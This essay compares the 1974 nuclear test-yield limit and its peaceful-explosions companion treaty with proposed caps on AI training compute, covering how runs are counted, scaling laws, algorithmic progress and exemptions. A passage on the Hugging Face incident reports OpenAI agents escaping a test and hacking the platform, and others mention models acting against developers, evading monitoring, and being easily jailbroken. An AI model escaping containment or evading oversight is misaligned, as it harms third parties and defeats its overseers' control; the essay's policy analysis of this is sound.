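The model is 28 percent above the cap by the European count and 2 percent below it by the Californian count. Small changes in training alter these results. If the company adds a second round of reinforcement learning of the same size, the Californian total rises to 1.07 × 10^24 and the model becomes illegal there too, but each run is still below its cap in the draft by Scher and colleagues. If the company instead pre-trained in 32-bit numbers, that stage alone would count as 1.6 × 10^24 under the draft and exceed the cap, but the European and Californian totals would not change.

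If the company released the synthetic data publicly, the European total would apparently drop to 9.8 × 10^23 and the model would become legal, although it would not have changed. The exception for public data is reasonable in a law that only triggers extra duties, but in a cap it would let companies move compute out of the total.

### Is there an AI version of "same place, same moment"?

The 1990 definition of a test works because an explosion happens in one place and is over almost at once. In AI training, however, chips in several cities can update the same parameters, and a developer can save a model and resume training it six months later. Two unrelated models can also be trained in the same building at the same time.

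Some AI proposals apply a test of place, but to hardware. Scher and colleagues treat chips as one cluster if they are physically together, if the connections between machines carry more than 25 gigabits per second in total, or if the chips are networked to work on the same task. The vetoed Californian bill, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act*, set its threshold at data-centre connections of over 100 gigabits per second. These definitions help an authority identify which chips to watch, but it cannot use them to tell which computations went into the same model.

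A limit on speed comes closer to "same moment" because it restricts how much computation can happen at once. Two of the eight proposals in *How to Catch a GPU* include a speed limit, one at 10^19 FLOP per second and the other at 10^20, and both cap total training compute at 10^27 FLOP. Reaching that total would take about 116 days at the higher speed and just over three years at the lower. A speed limit makes a forbidden run slower, which gives inspectors more time to find it, but someone still has to decide which computation counts toward the total.

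The best equivalent is probably to count two computations as one training run if the second starts from parameters that the first produced, wherever and whenever they take place. The European rule on a model's life already works largely this way. A cap would have to go further and ignore changes of ownership, because a model keeps its abilities when another company takes over the training. It would also need separate rules for distillation, which transfers abilities but not parameters. The two sides can measure the distance and time between explosions, but inspectors would have to rely on a developer's training records and saved copies to trace where a model's parameters came from.

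Counting by parameters would also eventually stop developers from updating harmless models, a problem the nuclear rule does not have. Each nuclear test is counted from zero, so a country that fires 150 kt today may fire another 150 kt tomorrow. A model's total grows with every update, so a developer that keeps updating a model for years, for instance to add recent news, will eventually reach any fixed cap. The agreement could exempt routine maintenance, but it would then need to define maintenance narrowly enough that developers could not use the exemption to make the model more capable.

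## Does training compute track danger as yield tracks destructive force?

Agreeing on how to count a training run's FLOP is useful only if the total gives a fair idea of what the finished model can do. Yield gives a fair idea of what a bomb can do because it measures the energy that does the damage. Training compute, however, is an input to a model, and developers keep learning to get more capability from the same amount.

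### What yield measures

The blast from a nuclear explosion spreads through a volume of air, and the volume of a sphere grows with the cube of its radius. The distance at which the blast can still do a given kind of damage therefore grows roughly with the cube root of the yield:

R₂ = R₁ × (Y₂ / Y₁)^(1/3)

where Y₁ and Y₂ are the yields of two bombs and R₁ and R₂ are the distances at which they do the same damage.

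The radius of blast damage grows with the cube root of yield. If a 15 kt bomb, about as powerful as the one used on Hiroshima, wrecks ordinary houses out to 1.7 km, a bomb at the treaty's limit of 150 kt wrecks them out to about 3.7 km. Ten times the yield therefore destroys less than five times the area, 42 square kilometres instead of 9. At 1,000 kt the radius is 6.9 km.

The range of burns and fires grows somewhat faster than this, and the height of the explosion also matters. But the rule works for any bomb, because a 150 kt explosion releases the same energy today as it did in 1974, whoever designed the device.

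Yield was a less reliable guide to military value than to destructive force. By the same cube-root rule, halving the distance by which a missile misses a buried silo helps as much as multiplying its warhead's yield by eight, so a small, accurate weapon could threaten more than a large, inaccurate one. However, accuracy is a property of the missile, which governments can limit in a separate treaty, whereas the improvements that a count of FLOP leaves out are part of the AI model itself.

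A model also has many more uses than a warhead. Hatz notes that critics of the nuclear comparison often point out that nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military technology, while AI is general-purpose. Two models trained with the same compute may differ greatly in how well they write software or break into computers, and no single number can express both abilities.

### Why regulators chose compute

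The case for using compute starts from scaling laws. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and several colleagues trained language models of many sizes and measured each one's loss, or average prediction error. When they divided the compute well between a larger model and more data, loss fell along a smooth curve:

L ∝ C^(−0.05)

where L is the loss and C is the training compute. Ten times as much compute lowers the loss by about 11 percent, and a hundred times as much lowers it by about 21 percent.

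An 11 percent fall in loss has no fixed practical meaning, unlike a doubled blast radius. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute points out that a forecaster must first tie loss to test scores and then show that the test matches real work, which is notoriously difficult. Heim and Koessler accept that compute is a crude proxy for capability and a cruder one for large-scale harm.

They still consider it the best available way to pick out models for scrutiny, mainly for practical reasons. Compute can be estimated before training begins, with little effort. An outside party, such as the company that rents out the chips, can check the total without learning how the model works. Training costs also rise with compute, so a threshold mostly spares small developers.

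Heim and Koessler add that a developer cannot easily evade a compute threshold, because a model trained with less compute will usually be less capable and so less risky. They say this holds only for a given design and training method. As methods improve, a developer can stay below the threshold and still build a more capable model. They regard this as gradual drift rather than circumvention. That distinction is reasonable for a trigger threshold, but a cap meant to prevent a certain kind of model fails whether the cause is drift or circumvention.

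### Algorithmic progress

The estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year comes from Anson Ho and colleagues (2024). They collected more than 200 published test results for language models from 2012 to 2023 and fitted a scaling law that also accounted for each model's date. They found that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months, with a 95 percent range of 5 to 14 months. This means it fell by a factor of about 2.8 a year, with a range of 1.8 to 5.3.

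This method attributes to algorithms any improvement that growth in model size and data cannot explain. Ablation is a more direct method, in which researchers train a model with and without a technique and compare the results. Gundlach and colleagues did this for six techniques in 2025. A forum reply, *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*, objects that the field has produced more than 40 and that the Chinese model families DeepSeek and Kimi use many that Gundlach and colleagues did not test. According to the reply, one of these, a method of adjusting parameters called Muon, roughly halves the compute needed by itself. Six ablations can at best give a minimum for the whole field's algorithmic progress, and they cannot cover techniques that companies keep secret.

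The most recent data come from OpenAI, which in November 2026 published the pretraining loss of 13 of its models, measured on a sample of its own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain 2026), written for the evaluation group METR, fits two straight lines to the figures. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and since February 2026 it has fallen by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast. Larger training runs, better algorithms or more code in the training data could each have contributed. The loss curve does not show how much each contributed, so it is weaker evidence about algorithms than the size of the change suggests.

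*My picture of the present in AI*, another forum post, guesses that 60 or 80 percent of AI progress comes from something other than larger training runs and more spending on data. If that is roughly right, a cap on compute would not limit the main source of progress. According to *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026), Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI expects a burst of new training algorithms, partly discovered by AI, as early as 2027.

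### Reinforcement learning, inference and distillation

In 2024, Heim and Koessler advised regulators to count only pre-training compute. Fine-tuning usually took about 1 percent as much compute as pre-training, and 14 percent in the largest case they knew of among language models. They also cited estimates that improvements made after pre-training could raise capability as much as using 5 to 20 times more training compute. Much of a model's capability could therefore come from a small share of its compute.

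Reinforcement learning has since made the problem easier to see. OpenAI's GPT-4o and the later reasoning model o1 have almost the same pretraining loss, but score 127 and 142.5 on an overall capability scale that Anthropic uses, according to 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026). Another reasoning model, o3, scores 149 with roughly the same loss as GPT-4o. Lorica attributes much of that gain to reinforcement learning.

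A cap on total compute would count reinforcement learning, which a limit on pretraining loss would not, but it would treat all FLOP as equal. Heim and Koessler objected to adding together compute from different training stages because scaling laws describe only pretraining, so nobody had evidence for what the combined total predicts. Two developers could each use 10^24 FLOP, divide it differently between the stages, and end up with models of very different ability.

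Developers can also improve a model's answers by using more compute to produce each one. In 2023 Pablo Villalobos and David Atkinson compared several techniques for doing this and estimated that a developer could typically cut training compute about tenfold by using 10 to 100 times as much compute on each answer. By that estimate, a model trained at a cap of 10^24 FLOP could match one trained with 10^25. Every answer would need the extra compute, which would discourage ordinary commercial use but might not deter a government or company with a few very valuable questions.

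Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, warned that this kind of reasoning would undermine laws based on the scale of pre-training. He also thought pre-training might be reaching a limit because developers were running short of text. The world had perhaps 300 trillion tokens of it, leading models already used about 15 trillion, and companies were reportedly disappointed with their latest large runs. OpenAI's loss figures have fallen faster in 2026 than before, which counts against that part of his argument. His warning about the laws has held up better, because capability now grows through both pre-training and reasoning, and a threshold for training compute captures only some of the growth from reasoning.

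Distillation, which means training a model to imitate another model's answers, also weakens the link between training compute and danger. For its 2025 paper on the reasoning model R1, DeepSeek trained one version of a 32-billion-parameter model by large-scale reinforcement learning and another by distillation from R1. The distilled version solved 73 percent of the problems from an American high-school mathematics competition, compared with 47 percent for the other, and took much less computation to train. Distillation needs a stronger model to copy, so it is mainly a way for other developers to catch up.

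### What Anthropic disclosed in December 2026

Until recently, outsiders could only guess how much these effects mattered at the frontier. In a March note, Willison (2025) quoted Anthropic as saying that Claude Sonnet 3.7 was not a 10^26 FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, but that future models would be much bigger.

Sam McCandlish's statement of 4 December 2026 suggests that most of them stayed below that mark, including some that advanced the frontier. He wrote on X that some took considerably less, and that people outside the company generally overestimate how much compute it uses.

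According to IT之家's summary, McCandlish concluded that compute has been a poorer guide to the pace of frontier AI progress than people expected, because many recent gains came from better algorithms. As AI does more of the research on algorithms, capabilities may improve faster even if training runs do not grow much. He said compute remains an important basis of AI development, but regulators should also consider what a model can do and how much it speeds up research. A threshold of 10^26 by itself may miss some highly capable models. He acknowledged that publishing the information would put Anthropic at some competitive disadvantage, but said the issue had become too important to keep secret.

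The statement gives no figure for any individual model. In his reply to backslashN's post, Vladimir Nesov noted that the exceptions may include the largest models, Mythos and Fable, and that the statement does not specify the number format. He had earlier guessed, partly from assumptions about Anthropic's profit margins, that training the Opus 4 models took 3 × 10^26 operations in 8-bit numbers. He now suspects that it used 16-bit numbers and took about half as much chip time as he had thought.

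McCandlish also cannot speak for other companies. He believes Anthropic trains more efficiently than its competitors, and Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4 is at least five times higher than the figure he gave. But Anthropic has little to gain from understating the figure, since it is asking for a lower threshold that would bring more of its own models under regulation. Developers can probably reach the frontier with less than 10^26 FLOP.

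backslashN calls this "really bad news" for most proposals for international agreements that rely on verifying compute. One such proposal, Plan A, would let researchers publish better algorithms because inspectors would be watching every group of chips large enough to make dangerous use of them. If dangerous models need less compute, smaller and unwatched groups of chips become a threat sooner. Another reply to the post infers that covert projects would be easier than Plan A assumed, so a pause could not last as long.

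Nesov replies that it depends on how much compute the dangerous capabilities require. He guesses that Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10^26 FLOP and that the new methods of 2026 cut the requirement by a factor of three. If both guesses are right, a developer would still need 10^26 FLOP to match Fable 5.0.

The draft by Scher and colleagues would cap training runs at 10^24 FLOP. A developer who can build a frontier model with 10^26 FLOP would need a hundredfold saving to build the same model under that cap, compared with the 500-fold saving that Grok 4 would need. The compute required would have to halve between six and seven times, which would take about four and a half years at eight months per halving. With the range of halving times that Ho and colleagues give, it could take less than three years or nearly eight.

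### The Hugging Face incident and the California review

In July 2026 OpenAI agents escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. McCandlish used the case to show how a compute threshold can fail, saying that relying on 10^26 FLOP alone had left the incident outside regulation. He attributed this to a California review, probably the AI safety report the state's Government Operations Agency released on 18 November 2026.

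There is little evidence that compute was the reason SB 53 didn't cover the hack. In *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, Pho (2026) reports the state's position that the hack did not meet the law's reporting threshold, which could refer to the size of the model or the seriousness of the harm. According to the National Law Review, the law's definition of catastrophic risk involves death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The hack appears to have fallen far short of both.

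Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, argues that the governor should have accepted his earlier bill, SB 1047. That bill's threshold also started at 10^26 operations, so the bill would not have helped if the model's size had been the only obstacle. The law's definition of an incident therefore probably mattered as well.

In October 2025 the Carnegie Endowment (2025) had already warned that better algorithms could bring riskier models under the 10^26 FLOP threshold. Danger can also come from weak security rather than capability, and a FLOP count cannot show how well a developer has secured a model. Carnegie gave the example of DeepSeek's models, which fell below the threshold. US government tests found them far easier to hijack, or to talk out of their safety rules, than similar models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

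The California report proposes standards for all AI companies, along with independent testing during training, development and deployment. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) also announces a proposed power to cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input. That would be a real cap, but recursive self-improvement is harder to measure than training compute.

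### What could a limit measure instead?

A lower threshold, such as Anthropic's proposed trigger of 10^25 FLOP, keeps the advantages of compute as a measure. Compute is no harder to calculate at 10^25 than at 10^26, but more developers can afford the smaller run, so regulators have more to watch and more harmless models fall within the rule. The gain is also temporary. If algorithmic progress halves the compute needed for a given capability every eight months, it would cancel a tenfold cut in a little over two years.

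The Machine Intelligence Research Institute therefore proposes a low cap together with restrictions on research, and would limit monitored runs to algorithms that existed before the agreement. It suggests that scaling laws might support solid predictions again if progress on algorithms and data stopped. Restricting research would thus make compute a better measure of danger, which is a strong argument for adopting the two rules together.

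But research is much harder to observe than training. An inspector can compare the code of a declared run with a list of approved methods, but no instrument can detect an idea that someone has worked out on paper or tested in a run below 10^22 FLOP. The institute acknowledges it is gambling that such illicit research won't be enough to produce superintelligence below that level. It also expects verification to become harder if AI models that can do research themselves are widely available.

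Heim and Koessler would keep compute as a first filter and add other measures. SB 53 already does this in a small way, since its strictest duties apply only to developers that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Revenue is easy to check in a company's accounts, but it measures the developer's resources rather than the model's abilities. The number of users might show how widely a model could cause harm, but nobody knows it before release. Another option is effective compute, which adjusts the FLOP count for the efficiency of the training methods. A run of 10^26 FLOP with methods three times as efficient as a reference method would count as 3 × 10^26. To check that figure, inspectors would have to agree on the reference method and then measure the effect of techniques that companies keep secret.

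Capability tests come closest to measuring what governments care about, but developers can run them only after training, so they may cross the limit by accident. The results are also less certain than a FLOP count. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute notes that testers may fail to draw out what a model can do, and that test results may not carry over to the real world.

Pretraining loss, the measure behind Pachocki's "common limits", has some appeal as a compromise because it reflects better algorithms as well as more compute, and developers can forecast it. Kaplan considers it an excellent research tool but, according to 凤凰网科技, sees problems with using it for a limit. It misses the gains from reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5, for example, has a lower loss than o3 but also a lower capability score (137 against 149), so a limit on loss would stop the weaker model first. A company could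 also change its training to make the loss look worse without weakening the model, at almost no cost.

His third objection is that a limit on pre-training would push companies toward more reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to produce models that act against their developers' intentions. Anthropic trains its models on thousands of simulated tasks, called reinforcement-learning environments, and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. Kaplan would add measures of the finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how far AI is speeding up AI research. These would cover what a limit on pre-training misses, but they bring back the uncertainties of capability testing.

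*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes limiting how a company divides its compute among different kinds of work. Each company would log the chip-hours of everything it runs and classify the work by whether it helps to improve capabilities. Capabilities work includes training, experiments, data generation and the AI agents that assist with them. The company would publish the shares, perhaps every two weeks, and an outside auditor would check them. In one illustration, capabilities research takes 66 percent of the compute without a limit. With a limit, it takes 20 percent, and 51 percent goes to serving customers.

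This would make it much easier to decide where one training run ends and the next begins, because all the runs count toward the same share. It would also slow algorithmic progress directly by limiting the experiments that produce it. The weak point is classification, because Dean and Larsen concede that they cannot define capabilities work precisely and that many cases are borderline. They think companies could cheat their basic method too easily for it to verify a slowdown, but that further measures could hold the error to about 6 percent even if companies tried to deceive the auditors.

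A limit on the share of compute a company uses for capabilities research would also need a limit on its total compute. If the company cuts that share from 66 to 20 percent but then acquires 3.3 times as many chips, it can do as much capabilities research as before.

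## How does development continue just under a limit?

By van der Vink and Paine's count, the United States set off about 220 underground nuclear explosions and the Soviet Union about 278 between 1976, when both countries began to observe the 150 kt limit, and ratification in 1990. That is roughly 16 and 20 a year. The Soviet total was higher even though Moscow stopped testing for 19 months from August 1985. According to the Office of Technology Assessment's *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), a study for the US Congress, the treaties on testing neither reduced the number of tests nor prevented new types of warheads.

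Many of the tests came close to the 150 kt limit. In *A Low-Threshold Nuclear Test Ban*, von Hippel, Feiveson and Paine (1987) published a distribution of American test yields from 1980 to 1984 with two peaks, one between 5 and 15 kt and one at higher yields. They attributed the second peak to the treaty. Western seismologists had to estimate Soviet yields from a distance, but statistical studies found that these estimates were also consistent with observance of the limit.

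### Developing a warhead without a full-yield test

The treaty limited only tests, so either country could still build and deploy a 500 kt warhead as long as it never tested one at full yield. Designers therefore had to work out how much they could learn from smaller explosions.

A modern strategic warhead explodes in two stages. In the primary, ordinary explosives squeeze a few kilograms of plutonium or uranium until a nuclear chain reaction starts. X-rays from that explosion compress and ignite the secondary, which contains fusion fuel and supplies most of the yield of a large warhead. Von Hippel and colleagues estimate that American primaries typically yield less than 15 kt, which probably explains the lower peak. Designers could therefore test every primary at full strength under the cap, which helped greatly because almost all the known reliability problems were in the primary.

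For the secondary of a large warhead, however, designers could fire a version that released less energy, compare the measurements with their calculations, and then calculate the yield of the full version. This extrapolation had limits. Alfred Starbird, who oversaw the American warhead programme, told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that a new design usually had at least one test near full yield at the end of its development, because small changes to make it safer or fit it to a missile could alter its performance (*Threshold Test Ban and Peaceful Nuclear Explosion Treaties*, 1977). Without that test, he said, any new large warhead would have to be a conservative design based on ones that had already worked.

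Von Hippel and colleagues thought that a country allowed about one test a year at 10 kt could slowly develop new weapons of up to perhaps 30 kt by extrapolating from its test results. At the same ratio, tests at 150 kt would support weapons of up to 450 kt, though the ratio may not hold at higher yields.

The laboratories also had data from tests done before the limit. The director of Livermore, one of the two American design laboratories, testified in 1987 that tests shortly before the limit took effect had let his staff certify the yields of the warheads for the new MX and Trident II missiles. Other research did not need a large explosion. To test how well military equipment withstands radiation, engineers could place it 40 metres from a 1 kt explosion, where the radiation is about as intense as it is 500 metres from a 150 kt explosion.

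*Nuclear Testing and the 1992 Moratorium* (Marsh, 1993), a study for the US Navy, called the record of predicting the yields of primaries "remarkably good". New primaries had performed very well in their first tests. But this record is weaker evidence about large secondaries, because designers could not test those at full yield, as they always could with primaries.

### Accuracy in place of yield

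A more accurate missile can do the same job with a smaller warhead. By the cube-root rule, a 150 kt warhead that lands about 210 metres from a buried silo damages it as much as a 1,000 kt warhead that lands 400 metres away. The treaty placed no limit on missile flight tests, so both countries could keep improving accuracy.

General Graves described the same trade-off in his oral history for the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers. The target and the missile's accuracy determine the yield a warhead needs, and designers try to get that yield from less weight. A lighter warhead allows a smaller and cheaper missile. Both countries were also putting several warheads on each missile, which required smaller warheads. Tests below 150 kt were often what designers wanted for these purposes.

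Accuracy could not replace yield against every target. The Heritage Foundation's *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* (1984) argued that if the Soviet Union kept strengthening its bunkers, the United States would need megaton weapons to destroy them. It added that bombers and cruise missiles lose accuracy when they take long routes around air defences.

The United States still had very large weapons. In *Nuclear Testing*, a 1988 debate with Robert Barker of the Defense Department, Cochran pointed out that the country had relied on the 10-megaton B-53 bomb throughout the years of the limit. Barker confirmed that nobody had tested the bomb at full yield in that time, but suggested that the laboratories might have tested it below 150 kt. When Cochran asked whether they had, Barker refused to say.

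### What the cap made harder

The critics had a stronger case on new designs. The Heritage Foundation complained that the United States had to use older designs for the MX and Trident II warheads, because those were the ones it had tested at full yield before the limit. Under the limit, engineers could not test the final versions at full yield. Supporters of the treaty thought warhead design had reached a plateau, with little left to invent. Two Livermore managers replied that the limit itself had caused the plateau.

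Starbird told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that the cap ruled out tests of new designs above 150 kt, but that his agency should still be able to meet the Defense Department's stated requirements. Ageing was a slower problem, because engineers would eventually have to rebuild old warheads, sometimes with new materials. Without a full-scale test, the government might have to accept less confidence that the rebuilt warheads would work. Starbird expected to maintain that confidence for the first five years.

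By 1988 Barker was saying that the United States accepted the limit because it could keep its existing warheads reliable at 150 kt. He described the past decade's modernisation as mainly "a repackaging of technology" to suit new missiles and bombers. This is consistent with the critics' claim that the cap held back new designs, but also with the military having little use for larger warheads. At the 1977 hearings Senator John Glenn had said of the limit that "we are not giving up anything really". He slightly understated the loss, since designers gave up some freedom and certainty, but the limit does not seem to have prevented any weapon that the armed forces had firmly asked for.

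### Predicting large training runs from small ones

AI developers also extrapolate. They fit a scaling law to the losses of small training runs and extend the curve to larger ones. Suppose three runs turn out as follows:

| Training compute (FLOP) | Loss |
|---|---|
| 10^21 | 3.00 |
| 10^22 | 2.67 |
| 10^23 | 2.38 |

Each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the loss by about 0.89. If the pattern continues, the loss will be 2.12 at 10^24 FLOP, 1.89 at 10^25 and 1.69 at 10^26. A developer under a cap of 10^24 FLOP could therefore estimate the loss of a model trained with a hundred times that much compute. OpenAI reported in 2023 that it had accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss from runs that used at most one ten-thousandth as much compute.

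However, small errors in the small runs grow as the curve extends. If the third run had given a loss of 2.40 instead of 2.38, a difference of less than 1 percent, a curve that levels off toward a minimum loss would fit all three points. That curve would put the loss at 10^26 at about 1.85 instead of 1.69, almost 10 percent higher.

Abilities are harder to predict than loss. OpenAI could forecast how often GPT-4 would solve certain programming problems, but on one reasoning test, larger models had been doing worse until GPT-4 reversed the trend. Some problems, such as unstable training, may appear only at full scale.

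Extrapolation is less useful for getting around a training cap than it was for the yield limit. Nuclear designers could deploy a warhead whose yield they had extrapolated, because the treaty allowed them to build it. An AI developer who predicts the results of a 10^26 run still does not have the model, because the forbidden run is what produces it. A cap on training therefore works more like a limit on building warheads than on testing them.

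Prediction would still help a developer prepare for the agreement's collapse. The developer could choose its methods and data in permitted runs, then start a large run quickly once the limit was gone. Von Hippel and colleagues saw a similar weakness in a 1 kt test limit, because laboratories could use the permitted tests to explore physics that would help them develop larger weapons if the treaty broke down.

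Missile accuracy has a closer counterpart in AI, because a cap on training compute alone would still let developers improve their training methods or use more computation for each answer.

### Chips built to fit export limits

Nvidia's chips for China are the clearest case of an AI company designing a product to stay under a limit. In October 2022 the US Commerce Department restricted exports to China of chips that reached both of two limits, one on computing speed and one on how fast a chip exchanges data with other chips. The second limit was 600 gigabytes per second, which Nvidia's A100 reached. By November Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, which computed just as fast but exchanged data at only 400 gigabytes per second. It later made a similar version of the H100, called the H800.

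Slower connections make it harder to use thousands of chips in one training run, but engineers can partly compensate with better software. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s.

The Commerce Department rewrote the rule in October 2023. It dropped the limit on data exchange, which brought the A800 and H800 under the rule, and added a measure of computing performance per unit of chip area to stop buyers from getting around the rule by combining many smaller chips. The main score was now a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. The rule covered chips that scored 4,800 or more, and many that scored at least 2,400. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, scored 2,368, just below the lower threshold.

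The H20 had about 15 percent of the H100's computing speed, but it could read its memory faster, which helps with running a finished model (inference). The rule had pushed Nvidia to sell China chips for inference rather than training. In April 2025 the US government began requiring a licence for the H20 as well, because of its memory and connection speeds. It started granting those licences a few months later.

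Nvidia could land so precisely under the limit because a chip's maker fixes its maximum speed in the design. Developers also control the total compute of a training run, so they could stop just short of a cap with the same precision. The Commerce Department closed each gap by changing its own rule, but the parties to a treaty would have to negotiate every correction.

### Have developers kept training runs below the thresholds?

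Nobody has established publicly whether companies hold training runs just below 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP to avoid legal duties. They have had the opportunity since October 2023, when President Biden's executive order required them to notify the government of training runs above 10^26 FLOP, describe their security measures and share the results of safety tests. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but the European and Californian thresholds have since taken effect.

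The loss of capability that Heim and Koessler expected to discourage evasion would deter developers only from large cuts to a run. A developer planning a run of 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP could cut it by a tenth, to 9.9 × 10^25, and lose very little capability. On the curve fitted above, the model's loss would rise by about half a percent.

A researcher could test for this behaviour by checking whether unusually many models fall just under a threshold and unusually few just above it, and whether that pattern began when the law took effect. Current data are too rough for this test. With errors as large as those in Epoch AI's estimates from test scores, a run of 9 × 10^25 could easily look like one of 2 × 10^26.

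Anthropic's disclosure about its 2026 Claude models included no exact totals, so it does not show whether the company planned its training runs to avoid regulation. But the company asked for a lower threshold, which would be odd if it were trying to avoid regulation.

The peak in nuclear tests near 150 kt is better evidence of what AI developers would do under a cap than data on thresholds that trigger reporting requirements. Even good data of that kind would be a poor guide, because writing reports is a much smaller burden on a company than giving up a training run.

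### Which work a cap stops depends on its level

How much weapons development a nuclear yield limit stops depends on the number chosen. Cochran thought even a 10 kt limit would stop little except new high-yield secondaries, and would have ruled out relatively few of the American tests of 1980 to 1984. A 1 kt limit would also have stopped the tests that the United States used to certify small weapons such as neutron warheads, but some research on new kinds of weapons could have continued.

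These differences come from the physics of the warhead. Von Hippel and colleagues calculate that a primary must release roughly 1 kt before boosting begins, in which a little fusion fuel speeds up the chain reaction, and about 10 kt to ignite a high-yield secondary efficiently. A limit below either figure would block a whole category of development, but the 150 kt limit was far above both.

Training compute has no known equivalent of these physical steps, so negotiators cannot predict which abilities a particular cap would block, though they can say more about the kinds of work it would affect.

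A cap as low as 10^24 FLOP would rule out new frontier models. It would also slow research on training methods, because developers could no longer check that improvements found in small runs still work in large ones. Warhead designers who could not test at full yield had the same problem. Developers would probably shift much of their effort to work that fits under the cap, such as better data, distillation and more computation for each answer. The yield limit did little harm when it shifted work toward missile accuracy, because a more accurate missile still carried a warhead of known destructive force. A training cap, however, could lead developers to the same dangerous abilities that it was meant to prevent.

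## Can exceptions for beneficial uses be used to get round the limit?

The 1974 treaty caps only weapon tests. Without the companion treaty on civil explosions, either country could have fired a 500 kt device away from its test sites, called it part of a canal project, and learned whether the device worked.

### One technology, two purposes

The White House told the public in 1976 that there is "no essential distinction" between the technology of a weapon and that of a civil nuclear explosive (Ford Library, *Treaties on the Limitation of Underground Nuclear Weapon Tests*, 1976). Kissinger instructed the American negotiators to guard against a country using civil explosions to develop new weapons, study the effects of a blast on military equipment, or check weapons it already had (State Department, *National Security Decision Memorandum 273*).

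*The Soviet Program for Peaceful Uses of Nuclear Explosions* (Nordyke, 1998) recounts that earlier, in 1958, it was a senior Soviet delegate who accused the United States of using Plowshare, its programme for civil explosions, as a "cover" for bomb tests. Plowshare did involve designing new nuclear explosives. Between 1963 and 1970 it used nine tests in Nevada to develop a digging explosive that would release less radioactivity.

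India made the issue more urgent in May 1974 by exploding its first nuclear device and calling it a "peaceful nuclear explosion", according to the Arms Control Association's *The Threshold Test Ban Treaty*. Earlier that year Iklé had described civil explosives as "de facto nuclear bombs" in his *Memorandum From the Director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency*. He thought a continuing civil programme would almost certainly be incompatible with a complete test ban.

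### The companion treaty

Talks on civil explosions opened in Moscow in October 1974 and took six rounds over 18 months, while the cap on weapon tests waited to go to the Senate. The Soviet side at first wanted no regulation of civil explosions.

The negotiators classified explosions by where they took place. Every explosion at a designated weapon test site counts as a weapon test, whatever its purpose, and the companion treaty governs explosions everywhere else. Both treaties limit a single explosion to 150 kt. Paul Warnke, Iklé's successor, told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that the limits were the same because it was very difficult to tell a civil explosion from a weapon. The negotiators had found no way to allow larger civil explosions without risking a military benefit. Because the limits were equal, a country could not test at a higher yield by mislabelling the explosion.

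The *Treaty on Underground Nuclear Explosions for Peaceful Purposes* still gives purpose a small role, since it forbids explosions with no peaceful application outside the weapon test sites. An agreed statement adds that developing a new nuclear explosive is not a peaceful application, so such work must take place at a weapon test site.

The 1976 protocol allowed observers at group explosions with a total yield above 150 kt. Besides measuring yields, they could arrive 20 days before the hosts began placing the explosives and visit sites within 10 km to check that the surroundings fitted the stated purpose. For totals between 100 and 150 kt, the two governments could agree to admit observers. In both cases, observers could not look inside the canister that held the explosive or read documents about its design. The hosts took any photographs the observers wanted, using an instant camera that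 the observers' government had supplied.

Observers could therefore confirm that a canal project was real, but not that weapon designers would learn nothing from the explosion. A civil explosion could also help a weapons programme indirectly. Both countries studied using nuclear explosions to hollow out storage space in salt, and a large salt cavity can muffle a later weapon test. The 1990 protocol therefore requires the two governments to agree on verification before either sets off a civil explosion above 35 kt in a cavity larger than 20,000 cubic metres.

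The companion treaty also allows for emergencies, such as a gas well burning out of control. Under the 1976 protocol, a country facing one could give as little as 30 days' notice instead of at least 90, but the planned yield could not exceed 100 kt, which was lower than the usual limit. Neither country may withdraw from the treaty while the cap on weapon tests remains in force, since that would reopen the gap for peaceful explosions.

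### What the equal limit cost

The clearest loss was a second Panama Canal, dug with nuclear explosives. Nordyke, then at the Livermore laboratory, gave the Senate committee figures for three possible routes. These would have needed between 115 and 386 explosives, the largest of them 1,500 to 3,000 kt each, or 10 to 20 times the limit. But an American commission had finished its study of the canal in 1970, and the United States had already given up on nuclear excavation, partly because of public concern about radioactivity.

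The limit did not rule out any civil explosion that either country had carried out. Nordyke reports that no Soviet civil explosive yielded more than 140 kt, and most yielded between 2 and 20 kt. The largest American field experiment yielded 104 kt.

Both programmes ended for other reasons. Plowshare closed in 1977 without putting nuclear explosions to regular industrial use. The Soviet Union carried out 122 civil explosions between 1965 and 1988, more than half of them to create storage cavities or map deep rock layers with seismic waves. It ended the programme in 1989 as part of a halt to its weapon tests.

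The companion treaty entered into force in December 1990, after the last of these explosions, so no observer attended one under its rules. The treaty shows what inspections the two governments were willing to accept, but not how well they would have worked.

If weapon tests and civil explosions have the same limit, a complete ban on weapon tests must also cover civil explosions. Robert Fri, the acting head of the American agency responsible for both kinds of explosive, told the senators in 1977 that the link between the two limits should apply "all the way down". The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 bans both, but it has not entered into force, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Peaceful Nuclear Explosions*.

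### The exemptions in the draft AI agreement

Scher and colleagues take the opposite approach. Their draft lets the agreement's technical authority exempt activities such as safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles and medical technology, and anything else its director-general considers safe. The United States or China could veto an exemption. An exempt training run could exceed 10^24 FLOP under supervision, and the draft sets no upper limit on the size of such runs. For runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, an exemption could instead create a presumption of approval.

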